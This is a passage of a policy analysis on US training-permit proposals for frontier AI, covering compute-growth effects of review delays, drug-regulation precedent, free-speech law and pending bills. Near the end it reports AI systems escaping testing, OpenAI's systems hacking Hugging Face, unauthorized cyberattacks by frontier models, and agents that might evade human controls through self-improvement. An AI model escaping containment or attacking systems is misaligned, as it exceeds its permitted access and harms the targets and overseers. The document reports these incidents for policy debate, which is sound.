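Much of that increase could come from chips that arrive during the review. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), and OpenAI's has recently grown about fourfold a year. At those rates, a company would have 22 to 26% more computing power after 60 days. It could make up the rest by training for three to six days longer.

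Each new model would then be back on the old trend, but customers would wait longer between models. On average, the newest model would be further behind the trend than before by about 30 days, half the length of the review.

A company can avoid the slowdown only if the law lets it use the new chips. Under the 2024 Act, a substantial expansion would have needed a new hardware permit, but a company could have applied for the cluster it expected to have at the end of the review. If a regulator instead limited every run to five times the size of the last approved one, perhaps because forecasts become less reliable over bigger jumps, applying for a larger cluster would not help, and the permit would slow growth.

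### Reviews or chips as the bottleneck

Reviews slow compute growth only if developers would otherwise have grown faster, and chip supply may soon be the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Leading labs can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Anthropic's spending on computing is still rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

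AI companies can't keep increasing their computing power faster than the world total for long. If two companies start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and their share grows by a third each year, they hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production allows. Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold annual growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

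Longer training runs will also contribute less to the growth in training compute. They have supplied about a third of it since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs should stop getting longer around 2027. Without the 1.4-fold annual growth in training time, compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

If chip supply allows only 2.5-fold growth a year, a company with a 60-day review could keep up by making 2.9-fold jumps, which is much easier than making 6.5-fold ones. A fixed delay is therefore more likely to slow scaling in the next few years, while the leading labs can still buy a growing share of the world's chips, than after chip supply becomes the limit.

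### Longer reviews, refusals and lost revenue

So far the delay has been constant. If reviews get longer every year, growth slows even when applications overlap. With a delay D(t) that changes over time, the largest run is C(t − D(t)), and its growth rate is:

g × (1 − yearly increase in D)

If the delay grows by 30 days a year, fivefold annual growth falls to 4.4-fold. A short delay that keeps growing can therefore set scaling back more in the long run than a long but constant one.

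The effect is larger when each generation must wait for the previous one. With reviews of 60, 90, 120, 150 and 180 days, the fifth model arrives 600 days late, compared with 300 days if every review takes 60.

Refusals also lengthen the wait. If a company has a 50% chance of passing each 60-day review, growth under the sequential model falls to 3.4-fold a year. At a 10% chance, it falls to 1.8-fold.

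Delaying a model also delays the revenue from it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of about $105 billion a year by August 2026, 3.5 times the January figure. It describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for computing power, and the computing power produces better AI. If the companies pay for each generation of chips with income from the last model, they can't avoid the rate effect by filing early, because the review delays that income too. T in the formula is then the time the whole loop takes.

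Investors pay for chips before the chips generate revenue, and data centers take so long to build that companies have already ordered much of the computing power they will use in the next two years. A predictable 60-day wait for approval probably wouldn't change many of those orders. Investors would worry more about a review that could take from two months to two years, or about a serious chance of refusal.

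A lab that uses its chips to serve customers during the delay can also save the income for the next run. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

### Compute and capability

A smaller training run doesn't produce a proportionally weaker model, because algorithms improve while the company waits. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides the most useful model of this relationship. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing it. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

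In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. After a short adjustment, this gives:

growth in time horizon = k × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

The constant k measures how strongly the time horizon responds to computing power, and r measures how strongly experiments improve algorithms. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon grows in proportion, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

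A training permit would delay large runs but not most experiments, so it should have a smaller effect than a general chip shortage. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this gives 17.5-fold growth in effective compute, the amount of compute that older algorithms would need to produce the same result. If permits cut the growth of training compute to fourfold and experiments continue as before, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The time horizon would then double every 7.6 months instead of every seven. If experiments also slowed, it would double about every 8.2 months.

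The evidence for the model is decent but limited. It predicts that, among models with the same algorithms, the time horizon rises in a straight line with training compute when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, but the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If larger runs do bring diminishing gains, losing some compute would matter less than the model implies. It would also matter less if human researchers improve algorithms without more computing power, a possibility the paper considers in an appendix.

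The loss also depends on whether the permit lets the company update its methods during the review. If the company has to train exactly the model it described 60 days earlier, it loses 60 days of progress in algorithms as well as in compute, and its effective compute is 38% below trend. If it can update its methods, it loses only the 23% from compute. A rule like the one in the 2024 Act, which required a new permit for new features, could therefore set developers back more than the wait alone would.

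Transformer reported that during the recent lull in pre-training, reasoning methods for a time gave gains similar to those from larger runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. Researchers waiting for a permit would also have reason to look for improvements that don't need a large run.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The model assumes that computing power for experiments limits progress in algorithms. It therefore excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. That assumption is becoming harder to rely on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers, though their research has surely not sped up at the same rate.

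If each new model makes research faster, a fixed review takes up a growing share of the development cycle. Suppose the first generation takes 365 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. The fifth then takes about 150 days. A 60-day review lengthens the first cycle by 16% and the fifth by 40%. Even if research took no time, a company that had to finish a 90-day training run before starting its next 60-day review could start a new generation only every 150 days, rather than every 90.

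A permit would therefore slow AI progress most when progress was fastest, which is when many supporters of permits would most want a delay. But the same feedback gives developers more to do while they wait. A lab with AI systems capable of research could have them improve its algorithms during the 60 days, and might end up with a much better plan than the one it submitted. If most progress came from software and didn't require large runs, a training permit would give regulators little control over it.

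### Whether growth catches up afterward

Chips keep improving during an AI pause, so developers could train much larger models afterward than before. Supporters and critics of pauses, who have argued for years about what happens when one ends, call this unused potential an overhang. If developers use it quickly, capability jumps back toward the old trend, and society has less time to adjust than it would have had with steady growth.

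*Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes two simple possibilities after a pause. Labs may catch up with an underlying curve, or they may resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Stein-Perlman expects an outcome in between. The answer also determines whether a leading lab that pauses loses its lead, so it matters to any country that requires permits when its rivals don't.

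There is little historical evidence that a delayed technology fully catches up to its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and rapid growth followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and major progress resumed only in 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach its earlier trend. Optical cables showed a clearer pause and recovery, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three design changes at once.

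A discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* raised another possible example of catch-up growth. Total tonnage data seemed to show it in the US Navy after the interwar naval limits, and perhaps in Italy's navy, but not in those of the other great powers.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why catch-up is rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave strict rules behind. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields. When a ban removes a major customer, suppliers of the main input improve it more slowly. For example, nuclear power's advocates think lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, but even they don't expect costs to drop to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

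These reasons apply well to a ban of several years but poorly to a 60-day review. Few researchers would change careers because of a two-month delay, and chipmakers would still have plenty of customers. To catch up after a short review, a developer would need only the 30% larger run described above. After a one-year pause, a developer on a one-year cycle would need a 25-fold jump to return to trend and would have to solve the engineering problems of two generations at once. Partial catch-up therefore seems likely after short, predictable delays and much less likely after long ones.

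A delayed company could also learn from competitors that didn't have to wait. If such learning were easy, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and considers the evidence inconclusive.

### What approval rules did to new drugs

Drug regulation provides the longest record of whether approval rules delay products or prevent them. Before 1962, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and it was approved automatically if the FDA did not reject it within 60 days. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects abroad, Congress required proof that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials and effectively ended automatic approval.

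Companies then introduced far fewer new drugs in the United States. The number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on compounds not sold before, fell from 233 in 1957 to 1961 to 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*).

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole decline. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from demand, such as the number of prescriptions. The model predicted many more new drugs after 1962 than companies introduced, and he attributed the difference to the new rules. He also found little sign that the rules had reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs.

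This method's weakness is that it attributes the effects of any other change after 1962 to regulation. Grabowski and colleagues list several possibilities. Companies may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious whatever the law required. Better science may have led companies to run more safety tests by choice. The FDA at first argued instead that only unimportant drugs had become rarer, but the share of drug sales that went to new compounds also fell, from 20% to 5.5%.

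To separate the effect of regulation from the other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. They measured productivity as the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, it fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Some shared cause was therefore reducing productivity in both countries, but because the American decline was about twice as large, they concluded that the amendments had at least doubled the cost of a new drug.

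One flaw in the comparison is that the British figures include only two years before 1962. Britain also introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies developed drugs for the American market, so the American rules raised their costs too. These last two problems would make the estimate too low, which strengthens the conclusion. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page strongly critical of the FDA, cites a 1981 study by Wiggins that also found higher costs and fewer drugs.

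The formula for lengthening reviews gives a rough test of whether the decline in drug introductions was only a delay. Average approval time rose from seven months in 1961 to 27 months in 1967 and then stayed there. That increase would have delayed 20 months' worth of drugs, cutting introductions over those six years by 28%. If the decline were only a delay, introductions should have recovered once approval times stopped rising, but companies introduced even fewer drugs from 1967 to 1971 than in the previous five years.

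Delay explains more of the drop in new drugs when the whole development process is counted, but still not all of it. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the time from first spending to introduction rose from three and a half years in 1961 to eight in 1970, which would halve introductions over that period, though they say their data on these times are rough. But American research productivity was even lower in 1970–74, after the lag had stopped growing. When they allowed for the lengthening lag, the estimated increase in cost per drug fell only from 2.4-fold to 2.2-fold. The rules probably delayed many drugs and also prevented some.

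Americans did catch up on some individual medicines. The FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while Britain continued to get them. After new managers cleared the backlog, American patients had a range of drugs closer to what was available in other countries, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*.

Recent work doesn't settle the question for new drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* examines generic drugs, which copy existing ones, and finds that more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after Congress eased the barriers in 2017. Its model implies that easier entry for generics benefits consumers overall but discourages innovation, so rules that hold back one kind of product can encourage another.

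Besides making companies wait, the drug rules required expensive new trials, and the share of drugs that failed in human testing rose from about two in three in the 1950s to more than nine in ten. A training permit that required only a plan and a security inspection would add little to the hundreds of millions of dollars that a run costs, so it would be less likely to deter companies. A permit would be more likely to deter smaller developers, or to deter companies generally if it required extensive experiments or was often refused.

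Delays could also harm growth more in AI than in drugs, because AI developers use each model to plan, pay for and increasingly build the next one. A drug company, by contrast, can usually develop a heart drug without waiting for approval of its new antibiotic.

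## Constitutional limits on requiring permission to train

Courts could strike down a training permit requirement on free-speech grounds. In the United States, a rule that requires people to get government permission before they speak is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be invalid. No court has decided whether training an AI model is speech, so supporters and opponents of permits argue from cases about films, encryption programs and chatbots.

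Soon after the Responsible Advanced AI Act was published in 2024, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". thezvi, who quotes Duffield, replied that such critics call every bill unconstitutional, and wished that someone would estimate the odds instead. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't address whether the act is an unconstitutional prior restraint.

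*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids a publication outright. To justify one, the government has to show that publishing would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a district judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

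An administrative prior restraint is a licensing system, which courts sometimes allow if it has the right safeguards. A training permit would be this kind of restraint if training were speech. An open-ended pause like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill would be closer to a classic prior restraint and harder to defend.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon that needed an export license. Daniel Bernstein sued because the rule stopped him from publishing and teaching Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed and found the licensing rules invalid, partly because they lacked firm deadlines and court review. But the panel's opinion is not binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it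 to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code does. In 2001, a third court relied on this reasoning to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

These cases help AI developers less than the slogan "code is speech" implies, because they concern text that people write and read. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 article on SB 1047, argues that a model's weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes or can read them. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) similarly describes weights as mainly instructions for machines. Mark and Scher agree about weights, but think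 the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. The Ninth Circuit panel appears to have left open whether object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is protected, though Mark and Scher say it refused that protection.

A file of weights carries no particular message, which is a better reason to doubt that it is speech than the fact that people can't read it. Nobody can read a music file by eye either, but it carries a song that someone meant others to hear. An article in Lawfare argues, however, that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, defends the outputs of AI systems as protected speech and expects most of the regulations now under discussion to fail in court.

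### Running a program and publishing it

Bernstein complained that he couldn't teach, discuss or publish his work. Under a permit requirement, the imaginary company could still publish its entire training program in a journal, but it would need approval to run the program on 100,000 chips. Similarly, a chemist can publish the formula for an explosive but may need a license to make it. This difference between publishing code and running it seems the strongest argument for treating training as conduct, and it holds even if the code is speech.

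Developers could reply that the right to speak includes the right to create speech. In a 2011 case about violent video games, the Supreme Court wrote that it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on a few large newspapers. A permit that restricts computing power for a few large developers looks somewhat similar. But the reply works only if the finished model is speech. The comparison with the tax is also weakened because Minnesota had singled out the press, while a compute threshold selects training runs by size.

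A ban on publishing weights resembles the encryption rules more closely than a training permit requirement does, because publishing gives other people something they may study or use to express themselves.

| What the government restricts | Best free-speech argument | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a threshold | Creating speech is as protected as distributing it | The developer can still publish its code and findings |
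| Publishing weights | Other people need them for research and expression | They carry no human message |
| Offering a model's answers | Users have a right to receive information | The rule targets dangerous uses, not opinions |
| Publishing AI research | Scientific writing is plainly speech | Only a grave and immediate danger could justify a ban |

The level of scrutiny also depends on the permit's criteria. A rule that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial connection to an important government interest. A compute threshold and a security inspection are among the most content-neutral criteria a permit could use.

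Testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is less clearly content-neutral, because testers judge what the model writes. Mark and Scher think such a test could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban people from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either was planning an imminent attack. They add that courts may find the danger of AI helping someone make biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control over AI.

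A permit refusal would be much harder to defend legally if officials based it on their dislike of a model's intended values. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of the documents that set those values raises First Amendment problems.

### What courts have said about AI so far

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot's output. A mother sued Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as WUFT (2025) reported. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes the ruling as cursory and notes that a company can't automatically appeal such a decision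 right away.

Newer cases raise related questions. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University. xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* page. Neither case is about training, and judges could decide both without addressing it. When Mark and Scher wrote, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software or the output of language models is speech.

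Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. That is good advice for training permits too, since Congress can add safeguards much more easily when it writes a law than during a lawsuit.

### What *Freedman* would require

Most of these safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set conditions for licensing speech:

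- The licensing body must approve the speech or go to court to stop it within a short, fixed period.
- The government has to prove that the speech is unprotected.
- A court must rule promptly.

Later cases narrowed the *Freedman* requirements. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the lead opinion did not require the city to go to court when it denied a license, because Dallas was licensing adult businesses and not judging particular works. In 2002 the Court held that a content-neutral permit for events in Chicago's parks didn't need the *Freedman* procedure, though it still needed clear standards and court review. A training permit based on compute and security might get this lighter treatment even if training were speech.

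The Supreme Court has never set a single maximum length for a review. In a 1971 case about importing obscene material, it allowed officials 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. If Congress combined those limits with a 30-day permit review, the imaginary company could wait up to 104 days after applying. With a 60-day review, it could wait up to 134 days, about a month and a half longer than its training run. Judges might accept a longer review for AI because a safety case takes more time to assess than a film, or they might find a two-month wait too long.

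Full *Freedman* protections would require large changes to the Responsible Advanced AI Act. Its 60-day target would have to become a binding deadline, and the agency could not delay a company by failing to respond. The Act could meet these requirements by granting approval automatically when the deadline passes, or by requiring the agency to sue by then.

Security inspections would also need a deadline. Dallas promised decisions within 30 days but withheld licenses until health, fire and building officials had inspected the premises, and the Court objected that those inspections had no time limit. A permit law would have the same problem if it automatically approved applications not decided on time, but made an exception for those awaiting a security inspection and set no deadline for the inspection.

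The Act's scoring system is also vulnerable, because courts reject speech licenses that give officials unlimited discretion. Scoring an applicant's reputation gives officials nearly that much. Favoritism in granting permits could therefore be unconstitutional as well as unfair. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were unconstitutional. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) says that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

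Finally, the Act would put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since *Freedman* requires the government to justify the restriction. thezvi quotes a clause that would stop courts from weakening a stricter rule without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

### What Congress can leave to an agency

A permit system needs a clear statute even if training is not speech. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approving frontier models is such a question. Biden used the Defense Production Act for his reporting rule, but they consider it a risky basis for permits because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict them.

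An order of doubtful legality can still delay a company that chooses to obey it. Writing about Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews, Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate a permit process without a plausible basis in statute, but that may be too optimistic about how quickly courts act. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to deny foreigners access to two models, the company withdrew them for everyone. Legion Legaltech sued 11 days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the Commerce Department's order uncertain, partly because someone who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code.

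The 2024 Act responds directly to *West Virginia* by stating that Congress intends to give the agency authority over the major security risks of advanced AI, and by expressly letting the agency make policy judgments about safety measures. Those provisions would probably answer the objection that Congress never meant to grant such broad power.

Before *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but they now decide for themselves what the law means. If the law required permits for models "very near" the frontier and the agency applied it to models a year behind, a company could ask a judge to reject that reading. A numerical threshold would leave less room for dispute.

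Congress can let an agency change the compute threshold if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court applied this fairly lenient test again in 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy program. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it. A law could start the threshold at 10^26 operations, set upper and lower limits for it, and list the evidence the agency must consider before changing it. The agency would also have to explain each change, because courts can overturn arbitrary decisions.

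Updating the rules could be slow. Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review for a proposed rule, a comment period of 30 to 60 days, and up to 90 more days of review for the final rule. Those steps alone can take 240 days. At its recent growth rate, frontier training compute nearly triples in that time. They also say that getting approval for new application forms could take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

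Congress can waive these requirements, and agencies can sometimes skip public comment in an emergency, but skipping it makes lawsuits more likely. In 2022 a federal judge struck down the mask mandate for planes and trains, partly because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had skipped public comment without a good enough reason.

### How a lawsuit could suspend the permit

A developer challenging the law would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement while the case continues. Judges consider who is likely to win, what harm waiting for a final ruling would do, and the public interest. Courts treat even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable harm, so a company that persuaded a judge that training is speech would be much closer to getting the injunction. The government would answer that a dangerous run could also do irreparable harm.

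Courts don't automatically grant injunctions, even in speech cases. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused to block California's law on algorithmic feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticizes the decision.

In 2025 the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people who haven't sued. This would matter little for training permits, because the ten or so companies that needed a permit could all sue. The Court also left open whether judges can cancel an agency's rule for everyone.

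Even a short injunction could have a lasting effect. If the imaginary company started training on the day it won the injunction, it would finish 90 days later. An appeals court that reversed the injunction after six months could stop the company from using the model, but the weights would already exist. The government would therefore ask for an emergency order within days, and would need it by about day 39 to stop the run before it passed 10^26 operations.

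Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause can't end without the new department's rules, so a company that persuaded a court to strike them down might only extend it. To shorten the wait, the company would have to challenge the pause itself.

The result could also depend on the severability clause, which sets out what courts should keep if part of a law is invalid. The 2024 Act calls for judges to amend an unconstitutional provision so that it still reduces security risks as far as the Constitution permits. thezvi likes this approach, but courts generally leave rewriting laws to legislatures. If a judge struck down the permit procedure but kept the ban on training without a permit, companies would have no lawful way to start. If the judge struck down both, companies could train without a permit until Congress passed a new law.

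## How likely training permits are to become law

Congress probably won't require permits for large AI training runs before 2029. Interest in AI rules rose sharply in 2026, and Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. But the bills with the broadest support would require audits, tests or safeguards, and would let developers start training without prior approval. Until January 2029, almost any bill would also need the signature of President Trump, who opposes mandatory licensing.

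### Four proposals in Congress

The table runs from the proposal least like a training permit to the one most like it.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What the government could do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Require safety frameworks and audits, and suspend a model in an emergency | House introduction, July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Make developers take part in federal testing before release | Senate introduction, September 2025 |
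| Unpublished Senate draft | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Block the release of models it judges unsafe | Talks at a standstill, September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I), Reps. Casar (D) and Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Pause the largest runs, then decide which companies may build advanced AI | Introduction, September 2026 |

The three introduced bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to start again.

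The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The sponsors revised the text over seven weeks and narrowed the part on state laws. Capitol Releases reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, then endorsed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied and published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

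The bill has three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Any developer that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of its deployment. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to retain a government-licensed verifier with access to its internal records at any time.

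None of these duties requires a developer to wait before training, but the bill would let the Commerce Secretary interrupt a run with an emergency order. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Unlike under a permit system, the company could train until officials found a danger, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing.

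Passing the FRONTIER Act could make a training permit easier or harder to enact later. The act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a register of developers and a supply of licensed verifiers, and a later Congress could give that office the power to approve runs. But it would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could raise the coverage thresholds, but apparently not lower them. States could no longer add their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This restriction doesn't clearly cover a state training permit, though it might cover one that relied on outside audits.

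The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In late August it was still waiting for a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte's separate bill to give CAISI a basis in law did clear a committee, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

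Obernolte also lacked the full support of his party's leaders. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in June that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation instead, the Miami Herald reported.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asks for, and any that released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't clearly require a model to pass the tests before release. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. This was a retreat from Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework, which called for licensing outright. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and appears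 to have got no further.

**The Senate draft** has the most powerful sponsors of the four. Thune is majority leader until January, and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. As of mid-September they had published no text.

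In September, Gold (2026) still called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. The talks had stopped by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. As of December 5, less than a month of that session remained.

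The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of the four that would stop a company from starting a large run until the government acted. It also has the narrowest support. Wilkins wrote in November that the bill was gaining support, but that it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would back it.

### What moved opinion in 2026

In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI later found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but was less certain that it had improved at finding them. Anthropic's decision gave legislators an example of a company withholding its own product from general sale because it considered the product too dangerous.

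Trump's June executive order on voluntary reviews was a large change for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting rule. But the order also disclaimed mandatory licensing, which committed the administration, on paper, against permits.

AI systems then escaped from testing over the summer, and in one of these incidents OpenAI's systems hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded by seeking to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The incidents still shaped the debate in December, when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) cited unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models as a reason people fear losing control of AI.

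The incidents strengthened the case for containment rules more than the case for permits, and Subramanyam's response fits that reading.

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites NBC exit polls from the November elections in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centers, many of those voters may have cared mainly about electricity bills. Still, technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development.

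### What Democrats plan for January

Democrats intend to introduce bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and liability for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story. The story lists no plan for a training permit. The closest is a campaign proposal by Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, for an independent agency with power to police AI companies.

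The contest for Senate majority leader has become partly a competition over AI policy. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter on November 19 asking both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan they could begin on their first day. Hickenlooper wanted outside evaluation of models and a select committee on AI. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little human involvement.

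Van Hollen's reply included mandatory independent evaluation, developer liability and a ban on recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Schumer's office promised "comprehensive legislation" without giving details. By one count in late November, 16 Democratic senators supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, three opposed Schumer without backing an alternative, and 31 hadn't made their position clear.

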